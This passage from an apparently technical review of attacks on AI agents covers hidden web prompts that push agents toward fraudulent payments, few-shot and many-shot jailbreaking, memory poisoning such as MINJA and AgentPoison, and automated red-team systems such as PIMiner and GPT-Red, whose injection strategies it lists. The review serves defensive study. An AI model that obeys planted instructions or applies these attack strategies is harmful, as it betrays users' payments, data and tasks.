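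The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text instructed AI systems to treat its address as the official one. Two of the 26 models accepted the site as genuine. GPT-5.4 did so when it was given the fake page among other sources, without the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it was given the fake page alone. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler included the official one, so the attack depends partly on what else the search returns.

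Zscaler says the tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The websites were real, but the payments took place in a sandbox. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that no payment matched the amount the site requested. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent made it.

An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says that the two campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report, on which the summary relies, doesn't document any.

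## Misleading examples in the context

Few-shot poisoning gives the target model false examples instead of orders or a new role. It takes advantage of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. In the notation that Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) use in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, the input contains $k$ questions $x_i$ with their answers $y_i$, followed by a new question:

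$$[x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{new}}]$$

The model works out what links the questions to the answers and applies it to $x_{\text{new}}$.

Suppose a cinema uses a model to label reviews as positive or negative. The prompt contains four labelled reviews as examples, and someone changes two of the labels.

| Review | Correct label | Label after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The acting was superb | Positive | Positive |
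| I left after an hour | Negative | Negative |
| Great songs, dreadful film | Negative | Positive |
| The music was the only good part | Negative | Positive |
| New review: lovely soundtrack, but I fell asleep | Negative | Probably positive |

The model would learn from the correct labels to judge the film as a whole, but it could learn from the changed ones that any praise for the music makes a review positive. The context contains no instruction to make mistakes, and half of the labels in the changed set are still correct, so a quick check might miss the problem.

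Few-shot poisoning differs from training data poisoning, in which the attacker gets false examples into the text a developer trains on. Training then changes the model's weights, and every application that uses the model inherits the fault. In few-shot poisoning, the weights stay the same and the model answers normally again once the examples are gone from its context, so the attacker needs a way to get them into the context each time. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, make the same distinction for an agent's stored records, which affect the model only when the application shows them as examples.

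### Invented dialogue

The simplest way to put misleading examples in the context is to type them into the prompt. The attacker writes a conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another, then adds the real request at the end. The attacker needs to control only their own message and have enough room in the context. This is usually a direct jailbreak, and forged earlier turns count as structural spoofing in the PIAtlas scheme.

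Wei and colleagues called their version the in-context attack. They took 20 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of about 500 harmful requests, and got harmful answers by attacking Vicuna, a small open-weight model. They then placed some of these requests and their answers in front of other requests. The table shows the attack success rate per request on AdvBench.

| Examples | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 |
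|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | No room | 79% |
| 20 | No room | No room | 81% |

The examples came from the same collection as the test requests, which may have helped the attack. On HarmBench, 20 examples raised the attack success rate against GPT-4 from 11% to 65%.

GPT-4 went from almost complete resistance with five examples to 46% with ten. Wei and colleagues explain such jumps by treating the model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe way of answering. Let $\lambda$ be the initial weight of the harmful one, and let $\Delta$ be the least evidence that each example provides for it. Their assumptions imply that after $k$ examples

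$$\frac{\Pr(\text{harmful})}{\Pr(\text{safe})} \geq \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\, e^{k\Delta}$$

Each example multiplies the odds of the harmful way of answering, so the effect can stay small for the first few examples and then grow quickly. With invented values of $\lambda$ = 0.001 and $\Delta$ = 1, the harmful way of answering has a weight of at least 13% after five examples and 96% after ten. This is consistent with the pattern in the GPT-4 results, but the team didn't estimate $\lambda$ or $\Delta$ for any real model. The argument also assumes that examples only shift the balance between the two ways of answering, without changing either one.

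The same reasoning suggests that a developer could protect a model with a few examples of refusals. In a test on Vicuna, two refusals at the start of the context lowered the success rate of the ten-example attack from 87% to 56%. However, the attacker can also add more examples.

### How success grows with the number of examples

Anil and colleagues took the idea further in 2024, when context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) had become much longer. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, summarise the results. The attack, known as many-shot jailbreaking, worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, and its effect followed a power law:

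$$L(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $L(n)$ is the negative log-likelihood of a chosen harmful response. If the model gives that response with probability $p$, then $L = -\ln p$, so a lower $L$ means a more likely response. $C$ is the value of $L$ with one example, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly $L$ falls as the attacker adds examples.

The probabilities below use invented values and a response of a single token.

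| Model | 1 example | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ($C$ = 4, $\alpha$ = 0.5) | 2% | 14% | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| Higher start ($C$ = 8, $\alpha$ = 0.5) | 0.03% | 2% | 14% | 37% | 61% |
| Slower fall ($C$ = 4, $\alpha$ = 0.25) | 2% | 6% | 14% | 24% | 37% |

For the original model with 16 examples, $L$ = 4 × 16^(−0.5) = 1, and $p$ = e^(−1), or 37%. These percentages are the probability of one exact response, not attack success rates, because a model can comply in many different words.

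The last two rows show that a defence's effect depends on which number it changes. Doubling $C$ means the attacker needs four times as many examples for the same effect, whether the original attack needed 16 or 64. Halving $\alpha$ squares the number needed to bring $L$ down to 1, from 16 to 256, and the gap widens for stronger effects. Earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) only raised $C$, which an attacker with enough room in the context could overcome by adding more examples.

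Ackerman and Panickssery found a more encouraging result on Llama 3.1 8B. They first confirmed that harmful responses became more likely with more examples, up to 48. They then trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. After this training, additional examples no longer made the harmful response more likely on three of the four test sets. Two of those three came from sources that the training hadn't used. The judges found almost no successful jailbreaks with the longest attacks tested.

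On the fourth set, the harmful response still became more likely, but slowly. The pair projected that jailbreaks would start working again at around 256 examples. That would take about 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context window they used but would fit in a model with a longer one.

Removing genuine role tags from the user's text, so that an attacker had to imitate them with made-up ones, stopped the jailbreaks on its own on three of the four sets. Combining this with fine-tuning worked best and preserved the model's ability to learn harmless tasks from examples.

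*PANDAS* (2025) casts some doubt on the power law, at least for small models. The study tested a strengthened many-shot attack on five open-weight models and reached success rates above 60% with 64 examples on Llama 3.1 8B. But success didn't rise consistently as the number of examples grew. The paper suggests that models of this size may lose track of long inputs, or that their developers may have trained them against attacks of a particular length. Both 2025 studies used small models, so they can't show whether the law holds for frontier models.

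### Examples that teach a wrong rule

Many-shot jailbreaking uses examples full of harmful content, which a filter might recognise, but the cinema's false labels contain no harmful content. To mislead the cinema's model, an attacker must control the examples that the application provides, for instance by editing a shared prompt file or adding entries to a store that the application searches. A user who types false examples into a private chat mostly misleads the model about that user's own question.

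Dong and colleagues taught a wrong rule to a question-answering agent that uses solutions to similar past questions as examples. For each of nine terms, the agent was to move its answer four letters forward in the alphabet whenever a question contained that term. The agent, built on GPT-4, followed the rule on 68.9% of such questions. Rates for individual terms ranged from 40% to 100%, but each was measured on only ten questions.

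The questions came from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test with options A to D, so every shifted answer fell outside the available options and a simple program could catch it. A rule that produced another valid option would be much harder to spot. The model may also be unable to distinguish it from a legitimate rule, because developers use examples to teach local rules that a model couldn't guess. The cinema, for instance, might actually count praise for the music as a positive review.

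The false examples also lowered accuracy by ten percentage points on questions without the chosen term. The team suspects that the agent was retrieving too few good examples, about 3.2 out of five on average. Accuracy improved when they let it retrieve more.

### False records in an agent's memory

In the forwarding example, the contractor added fake jobs to a store of past work that guided the assistant. Many agents fill such a store themselves by recording each task and how they carried it out. An attacker who gets a false record into this memory can affect other people's tasks long afterward. According to Damianakis and Psounis, vendors' rankings give no authority to automatically saved memories. But the application retrieves past solutions so that the model will copy them, and a model that treated them only as information would lose much of their benefit.

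Three attacks show how much access this takes.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed the attacker could write directly to part of the store. The victim's query also had to contain a trigger, a short phrase chosen in advance, which made the application retrieve false examples of the attacker's chosen action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker usually has no access to the store and can't put the trigger into someone else's query.

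The MINJA attack requires only an ordinary account, but the agent must keep one memory for all its users. In the medical test, the attacker asks about one patient and adds a false claim that the data is now under another patient's number. The agent accepts the claim in its reasoning, and the application saves the question and the reasoning together. The attacker then repeats the process, shortening the claim each time until the saved question looks normal. The agent continues the false reasoning because the records already saved serve as examples. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records and looks up the second patient instead.

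In *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), the attacker supplies a document that contains code, such as a software project's README file. In the study, an agent read the document and ran the code, which created a memory containing records of supposedly successful past tasks. Some of these records recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks. The attack requires the agent to run the attacker's code, which is a demanding assumption because an attacker who can achieve this may have more direct ways to do harm.

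| | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemoryGraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access assumed | Can write to the store; trigger in the victim's query | Can send queries to an agent with shared memory | Can supply a document whose code the agent runs |
| Share of memory poisoned | 0.09%, 0.04% and 0.3% for three agents | Roughly a fifth or more | 9% (10 of 110 records) |
| Retrieval | Only false examples retrieved for 81.2% of queries | No separate figure | 47.9% of retrieved records were false (23 of 48) |
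| Final success | 62.6% of queries | 76.8% of queries about the victim | Not measured |

MINJA's share of poisoned records is an estimate. Its medical tests mixed 15 attack queries with 50 harmless ones and four existing records, but saving several versions of each attack query would increase the share. The agent produced the intended false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack queries, so getting poisoned records into memory was the easier part of the attack.

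AgentPoison's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, but that figure matches its retrieval rate. Even the final success rate of 62.6% looks too high. In one question-answering test of a rival method, all the retrieved examples were false for just 1.2% of queries and the agent never took the target action, yet the method scored 45.1% for final success. The agent got about half of these questions wrong without any attack, so the measure probably counts ordinary mistakes as successes.

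Srivastava and He claim that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only how often it retrieved them.

### When legitimate records compete

Like a planted email or web page, a false record has no effect until the application retrieves it, and it must compete with other records for a few slots. The agents in the MINJA tests retrieved between three and five records per query.

AgentPoison mostly avoids this competition. The application matches queries to records by comparing numbers that represent their meaning. Chen and colleagues chose triggers that moved the query far from all the legitimate records and close to the false ones, so 20 false records among roughly 23,000 could be enough. Removing the part of the method that keeps triggered queries away from legitimate records reduced retrieval of the false records from 65.5% to 25.5% in one question-answering test.

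MemoryGraft has no trigger, so its false records have to resemble everyday tasks. These records made up 9% of the memory but 48% of what the agent retrieved, about five times the share expected by chance. However, the attacker's code also wrote the 100 harmless records, and the researchers wrote all 12 test queries, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent with a real history would retrieve the false records.

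Dong and colleagues tested competition directly by keeping the number of attack queries fixed and increasing the number of harmless ones. The table shows the attack success rate per query about the victim.

| Harmless queries | Patient records | Medication records | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

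The attack on patient records became less than half as successful, while the shopping attack was hardly affected. The team's explanation is that questions about patients are short and similar, so a legitimate record about another patient can match a query as closely as the false one. A product name probably makes a query more distinctive. Retrieval may not account for the whole drop, because the share of attack queries that planted a false record also fell, from 100% to 82.2%. 100 queries is still very few for a busy agent with many users.

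Others have found the same effect. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence with a mathematical guarantee, reports that legitimate memories already in the store dilute attacks and gives a formal account of how much they do so. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises the original MINJA evaluation as largely idealised.

Filtering the records is difficult. A detection prompt that Dong and colleagues wrote specifically for the medical attack flagged 131 of 135 attack queries on patient records but none of the 135 in the shopping test. A more general prompt caught 123 of the patient-record attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. Rating entries for trustworthiness can also fail. Promptfoo's *Agent Persistent Memory Poisoning*, a summary of the 2026 retest, notes that Gemini 2.0 Flash could give false entries a perfect trust score when they came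 with a justification.

Srivastava and He suggest that an agent should cryptographically sign the records of its own successful tasks and ignore all others. They haven't tested this. Signing should stop records that come from someone else's file, but in MINJA the agent writes the false record itself, so the signature could well be valid.

### Newer agents and memory systems

More recent tests give the attacker less access and cover more kinds of memory. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), by Torres, Shrestha and Misra, the attacker could only send an email or a similar message. Across five agent designs and four models, the agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and it affected a later task about 60% of the time. Some of the content was false facts, such as a colleague's supposed new email address, so these rates don't measure misleading examples alone.

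*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents. Without defences, poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of responses toward the attacker's goal, although the agents still did at least 91% of their tasks correctly when their memory was clean. Poisoned memories that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those from users. Cleaning the memory reduced the overall rate of shifted responses to 27%.

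Saving and retrieving less would reduce agents' exposure to poisoning but also hurt their performance on long tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that exposure and performance both increase when agents save and retrieve generously.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) insert a poisoned text into a single tool result, then check separately whether the memory system stored it, whether later tasks retrieved it, and whether the agent acted on it. They leave out the task in which the agent first reads the text, so any later effect must come through memory. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model, all five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees.

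They also distinguish a poisoned record that stays in memory from one that spreads. If an agent retrieves a false record and acts on it, the application may save that task as a new record, which can then serve as an example for later tasks. Deleting the original record would then not be enough to stop the attack.

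## How a red-team agent sorts and chooses strategies

The agents in the memory experiments stored their past tasks and retrieved them as guides for new ones. Many red-team agents do the same with past attacks. The important questions are what they record about an attack and how they decide what to try next.

### What a strategy record holds

A strategy record describes a way of building attacks instead of one finished text. For a red team that tests the email assistant, an invented record might look like this:

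| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | The planted text presents the attacker's action as a step that the user's task requires |
| Suitable targets | Assistants that follow written procedures without checking with the user |
| Suitable tasks | The user wants a process completed, and the attacker wants an email sent |
| Past results | 6 successes in 20 tries |
| Known failures | Fails when the user only wants a summary, because a summary has no steps to complete |

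Systems differ most in the last field. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of failed prompts and checks each new prompt against it. This prevents exact repeats but not reworded versions of the same bad idea. *ASPIRE* (2026) instead stores the conditions under which a useful strategy may stop working. It treats these conditions as assumptions that new evidence can overturn, so one old failure doesn't permanently rule out a strategy.

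### Libraries that people write and libraries that grow

RedAgent (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier study's list of persuasion techniques, such as misrepresentation and expert endorsement. A model sorted jailbreak prompts from the internet by technique and added new techniques for prompts that didn't fit the list. During testing, the system mainly learns how to use the list. Its long-term memory holds successful attacks, tagged by kind of goal and technique, and its short-term memory holds the last few attempts. After a failure, a planning model can return to the original goal, change the technique, reword the prompt or simply try again.

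Xu and colleagues ran RedAgent against six models and looked at which techniques appeared in the successful attacks. Misrepresentation made up 58.7% of the effective strategies against GPT-4 and 37.2% against Gemini Pro. They conclude that each model has its own weaknesses. That may be true, but these percentages are shares of successes and don't show how often each technique works. A technique that works in 40 of 80 tries has a larger share than one that works in 9 of 10, despite its lower success rate. And because the planner consults past successes, a technique that happens to succeed early will be tried more often later.

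*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy as any added text that raises the judge's score. Its system starts with an empty strategy library. It compares two logged attacks, and if the second scored higher, a model describes the difference and stores it with a name, a definition and an example. To choose a strategy later, the system finds records of responses similar to the target's latest one and picks the strategies that raised the score most after those responses. If the library has only weak strategies for the situation, the system instructs the attacker model to avoid them and invent something else.

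The definition is easy to automate, but it can lead the agent to record noise as a strategy. Targets and judges are inconsistent, so a score can rise by chance, and the summarising model will still find some difference between the two texts and name it.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes many of its new strategies from research papers. One agent searches recent papers on jailbreaks, rates them for novelty and reported success, and turns promising ideas into code. A new attack that succeeds on fewer than 30% of a small validation set goes back for revision. For each attack in the library, the system records its success rate, how many queries it needs and how often it has been used. A model then chooses attacks for each test case, with instructions to balance proven combinations against little-used ones.

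The test used 240 harmful prompts from HarmBench. The rates below are per prompt.

| Target model | AutoDAN-Turbo | AutoRedTeamer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 28% |

The paper's caption reports a higher success rate on all models, but the GPT-4o row contradicts this. On Claude, part of the gain probably comes from one item in the starting library, a jailbreak by a well-known human expert that succeeded on 14% of the prompts without any help from the system. AutoRedTeamer's clearest advantage is that it needed only 82 queries to build its library, compared with about 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo.

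Combining human-written attacks with a system's own additions seems to help a little. On Llama 3.1 70B, the human-written attacks alone had a 75% success rate, and the attacks the system added had a 78% success rate. Together they reached 82% in the paper's tables, or 86% in its text. Liu and colleagues found that AutoDAN-Turbo's own strategies reached 88.5% on a version of GPT-4, and that adding seven human-designed ones raised this to 93.4%. The gains are small, and the two kinds of library seem to break mostly the same cases.

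Some recent systems also change the red team itself. In AgenticRed, a model writes several complete attack programs, tests them on a few cases, keeps the best, and uses it as a starting point for the next generation. *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) lets a learned controller reorganise the red team partway through a case.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning writes an attack, a judge rewards it if the attack succeeds, and training adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded attacks more likely. The model doesn't need a library of strategies because its weights store what it learns about strategy, though a tester can't read it there.

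RL-Hammer, a system from 2025, uses a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same case. In its usual form, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the learning signal

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the group and $\sigma_r$ is its spread. If one attempt in eight succeeds, training pushes the model toward that attempt and away from the other seven. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the case.

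Yuan and colleagues write that a strong target gives an attacker too few rewards to learn from, while an attacker trained on a weak target tends to learn tricks that fail elsewhere. *PISmith* (2026), a system for testing injection defences, uses entropy regularisation to make training more stable. This technique generally rewards a model for keeping its output varied, so that it doesn't settle on a few phrasings before it has found one that works.

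GPT-Red is a far larger version of the same idea. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI trained it against other models that were learning to resist it:

1. The system picks a task, a target model and one place where an attacker could realistically write, such as a single tool result.
2. GPT-Red tests drafts on the target, reads the results and submits a final attack.
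3. Automatic checks give no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The target continues its task with the attack in its context.
5. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works. The target gets one for resisting and finishing its task.

The choice of targets strongly affected how varied the attacks were. The attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies when it had only one target, but many targets that resisted different attacks gave it a reason to look for each one's weakness. In a separate run against nine fixed models, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

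That result complicates the common complaint that reinforcement-learned attackers transfer poorly. An attacker can transfer to a new model even when one of its old attack texts fails there, because it may easily write another that works. Wallace and colleagues report this kind of transfer for GPT-Red, which found more working attacks than human red-teamers in scenarios it hadn't trained on, taken from a public injection contest. It also manipulated an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office after practising on a simulation. Attack texts can transfer too. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that many of the prompts its reinforcement-learned attacker wrote also worked on other models and tasks.

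OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its own models, so it had good reason to pay for an attacker this strong. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, an amount few other testers could afford.

### PIMiner

PIMiner tries to get similar results without changing any weights. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), who present it in *Agent Against Agent*, argue that ordinary search methods such as TAP do worse than reinforcement learning because they start from nothing on every test case, while a model in training carries over what it learned from the last one. PIMiner saves what it learns from each test case in files that people can read.

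The system tests agents for indirect prompt injection. Each test case consists of a user's task, a place for planted text and an action the attacker wants. PIMiner handles a set of cases in three stages:

1. The router, a model that chooses strategies, reads a short summary of every strategy file and picks the three that best suit the target and the test case. If nothing fits, it can pick a blank template, and the attacker starts from scratch.
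2. The attacker model writes an injection and sees the result. After a failure, it explains what went wrong and revises the text. It gets up to ten attempts per case.
3. When all the cases are finished, a model called the digester reviews the successes and failures and updates the library.

The attacker has three levels of memory while it works.

| Memory | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
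| Long-term | The strategy files that the router picked | Across all benchmarks and targets |
| Dataset | Short summaries of finished cases, both successes and failures | One benchmark with one target |
| Sample | Earlier attempts at the current case, their results and the attacker's explanations | One case |

Suppose PIMiner is testing the email assistant on twenty inboxes. Its long-term memory shows that a fake procedure has often worked on similar assistants. The dataset memory shows that it worked on this assistant in two of the first five inboxes. The sample memory shows that in the sixth inbox the assistant mentioned the suspicious email to the user, so the attacker should try something less conspicuous.

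### How the library changes

The digester sorts each successful attack by its mechanism. Changes in wording or subject aren't supposed to count. It then does one of three things:

- If an existing strategy already covers the attack, it adds the attack to that file as another example.
- If the mechanism is familiar but worked in a new kind of place, it widens the strategy's scope. For example, a fake procedure that had worked only in emails might now work in a calendar entry.
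- If no file describes the mechanism, it creates a new one.

Failures narrow a strategy's scope. If a strategy repeatedly fails on cases where it was predicted to work, the digester weakens that claim in the library and adds the circumstances to the file's list of failure conditions. A run with no successes can therefore still improve the library. Each change must cite at least one actual attack, which should stop the digester from adding advice that merely sounds plausible.

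The training produced seven strategies:

- A fake official procedure makes the attacker's action a required step.
- Planted text imitates a new message from the user.
- Planted text claims to continue a message from someone the target already trusts.
- An invented history makes the action look like unfinished work that the user has already approved.
- The attacker's text sits inside a piece of information that the user asked for.
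- A supposed format rule dictates part of the final answer.
- The request looks like an ordinary part of a program's code.

None of them gives the target a new persona, which is consistent with how rare scenario framing is in LLMail-Inject. The invented history resembles few-shot poisoning because it forges earlier turns of a conversation, but the library contains only one example of it.

The library has ten files for these seven strategies because three of them appear twice, once for each of the two training benchmarks. Under its own rule, the digester should have widened the existing file when it found a familiar mechanism in a new setting. The sorting evidently depends somewhat on the setting as well as the mechanism, so counting files would overstate how many different ideas the system has found.

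The examples are also spread very unevenly across the strategies. The fake procedure has 50 and the imitated user message has 29, together about 80% of the total, while the other five strategies have between one and eight each. All eight examples of the trusted-sender strategy came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 18 of the 29 imitated user messages came from GPT-5 nano, a small model. Like RedAgent's shares, these counts include only successes, so they don't show how often each strategy failed.

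### Results on 21 and 30 test cases

PIMiner trained on 20 cases from IPIArena, a benchmark drawn from a public injection contest, and 20 from AgentDojo. It ran these against four targets: GPT-5 nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues then froze the library and tested it on 21 other IPIArena cases and 30 other AgentDojo cases. The table shows the number of cases in which at least one of up to ten attempts succeeded.

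| Target model | Target in training? | IPIArena (21 cases) | AgentDojo (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 17 (81.0%) | 22 (73%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 16 (76.2%) | 26 (86.7%) |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 13 (61.9%) | 16 (53.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 9 (42.9%) | 12 (40.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 1 (4.8%) | 1 (3.3%) |

With only 21 cases, the success rates are imprecise. Nine successes in 21 are compatible with a true rate of about 24% to 63%, and 13 in 21 with about 41% to 79%. These ranges overlap, so IPIArena alone doesn't show that GPT-5.1 is easier to attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranges also assume that the cases are independent, which isn't fully true because later cases benefit from the dataset memory of earlier ones.

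The library transferred well to three of the four models in the table that were outside the training set, but almost completely failed on Claude Opus 4.5. It also transferred to InjecAgent, a benchmark it hadn't seen. On 30 cases from that benchmark, PIMiner succeeded every time against GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, although these are all weak targets.

The paper also reports that PIMiner's first attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 28.6% of the IPIArena cases, compared with an average of 1.0% for human contestants. But PIMiner had already practised against this model on cases from the same benchmark and could learn from other test cases as it went. The human average presumably includes many experiments by people still learning how the target behaved, so the gap is weak evidence of who is better at attacking models.

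Against reinforcement learning, the comparison on AgentDojo is closer.

| Target model | PISmith | PIMiner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-5 nano | 38% | 53% |

PISmith trains a separate attacker for each target, while PIMiner uses the same library for all of them. But PIMiner beats PISmith on only one of the three models, GPT-5 nano, which is also the only one it trained against. Wang and colleagues took PISmith's figures from its own paper instead of rerunning PISmith, so the two systems may not have been tested on the same cases.

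### Which parts of PIMiner help

Wang and colleagues removed parts of PIMiner and tested it on IPIArena against four models that it hadn't trained on. They left out Claude Opus 4.5 because attacks on it almost never succeeded. The ablation therefore shows which parts help against models that PIMiner can already attack successfully.

The library and the dataset memory together raised the average success rate by 19.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and by 17.8 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with an attacker that remembers only its attempts at the current case. Each also helped on its own. Testers who have no library can still benefit from the dataset memory, since it needs only earlier cases from the same test.

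The router mostly saves money by shortening the attacker's input, which fell by 43% with Haiku and 61% with Sonnet. Success fell by 1.2 points with Haiku, or about one case across the four targets, and rose by 7.5 points with Sonnet, or about six cases. Irrelevant strategies may distract the attacker, which would explain the gain with Sonnet, but a difference that small could also be chance.

The library also helped other attacker models. The team added it to PAIR, a simple method in which an attacker model keeps revising one prompt, and tested six attackers from outside the Claude family against GPT-4o mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 14% to 52%, or from three cases to eleven. Other models can evidently use what the files contain, which is an advantage over reinforcement learning, where the knowledge is harder to transfer out of the trained model.

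Wang and colleagues put the cost of training PIMiner at about $20, compared with more than $100 for reinforcement learning against a model like GPT-5. But the $20 covers only the queries to the targets. The attacker, router and digester ran on a Claude subscription, and the paper's table lists their work at about $127, so someone who paid for everything by use would spend nearly $150. PIMiner does need far fewer queries to the target. Its training takes at most 1,600 runs (eight sets of 20 cases with ten attempts each), while reinforcement learning typically takes 10,000 or more.

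### Do injections need different strategies from jailbreaks?

Wang and colleagues say that AutoDAN-Turbo's approach doesn't simply carry over to prompt injection. In their view, a jailbreak strategy depends mainly on the harmful objective, while an injection strategy has to fit both the user's task and the task the attacker wants to inject.

The part about injections has good support. One of PIMiner's own strategies hides the attacker's text in information that the user asked for, which can't work if the user asked for something else. In LLMail-Inject, GPT-4o mini usually followed only text that seemed to continue the user's task. *Learning to Inject* adds that a target may agree to help but still make a tool call the attacker didn't want, so a reward for agreement, which suits jailbreaks, is only a rough guide for injections.

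GPT-Red's training reflects the same difference. For injections, the attacker gets a reward if the planted text causes a specific action within the rules. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. OpenAI also had to reject jailbreaks that already contained the harmful content and only asked for a translation or similar change, since the answer would give the user nothing new.

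The choice of strategy seems to depend on the target and its setting for direct jailbreaks as well as for the other attacks in this report. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) ranks its strategies separately for each category of harm, but AutoDAN-Turbo chooses by the target's last response, and RedAgent also adapts to the application. When RedAgent attacked a mathematics chatbot, it presented the harmful request as a mathematical problem. Xu and colleagues also found that the mix of successful techniques differed between models.

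It's also unclear how much an injection improves when it fits the user's task. In the ContextLure experiments, making a plain attack more persuasive helped it more than adding a detail from the user's conversation. Hiding the user's task from the router or the attacker would test the effect directly, but PIMiner's ablation didn't include this. If the success rate hardly changed, the library would mostly contain general ways to make planted text convincing.

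### Dividing tries among strategy families

An agent with a library of strategies must still decide how to divide a limited number of attempts among them. Using only the strategy that has worked best so far finds successes quickly but may miss other weaknesses, while dividing attempts evenly wastes many of them. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds.

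The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from any experiment. A red-team agent has tried three strategy families 20 times each, on different test cases. Before the test, it treated every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which is known as a uniform prior. After $s$ successes in $n$ tries, its estimate of the rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

| Family | Successes | Estimated rate | Range with 95% probability |
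|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 20 | 7/22 = 31.8% | 15% to 52% |
| B | 2 of 20 | 3/22 = 13.6% | 3% to 30% |
| C | 0 of 20 | 1/22 = 4.5% | 0.1% to 16% |

Family C gets an estimate above zero because 20 failures are weak evidence. If its true success rate were 5%, it would fail 20 times in a row with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, and at 10% the probability would be 12%. Under the same prior, there is about a 12% chance that C is better than B, and it would take 58 failures without a success to be 95% sure that C's rate is below 5%.

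An agent that went by the raw rates would give C a score of zero and might never try it again, even if that score was wrong. One alternative is Thompson sampling, which Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) use with a uniform prior in *RedTWIZ*, a system for testing coding assistants. Before each try, the agent draws a random plausible rate for each family from its current estimates and picks the family with the highest draw. In the example, it would pick A about 93% of the time, B about 6%, and C less than 0.5%. These shares change as new results come in.

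That is sensible for an attacker who wants as many successes as possible, but a tester usually also wants to know about C. *JailbreakSkill* uses an upper confidence bound, a rule that gives extra credit to options with few tries. *TreeTeaming* (2026), which tests models that read images, limits the number of attempts on each strategy and looks for new strategies when none of the current ones qualifies. A tester could also reserve a fixed share of the budget for families that have failed so far. PersonaTeaming had no comparable rule for its personas.

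All of these rules need enough tries to tell the families apart. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which chooses among attack styles in this way, beat a rival method only when its query budget allowed enough exploration. *Red-Bandit* also suggests using the chosen styles to diagnose the target's weaknesses, but with a small budget they may only reflect which style happened to succeed first.

The calculation also assumes that each family has one success rate. Suppose C works half the time when the user asks the assistant to make a payment and never otherwise, and one test case in ten involves a payment. Its overall rate is then 5%, and there's a 12% chance that 20 random cases include no payments. In that case, C's record would accurately show 0 successes in 20 attempts, which would be a poor guide for testing an assistant that pays bills. If the record also listed the tasks behind those 20 failures, a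 router could detect that nobody had tried C on a payment.

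## How often each kind of attack succeeds

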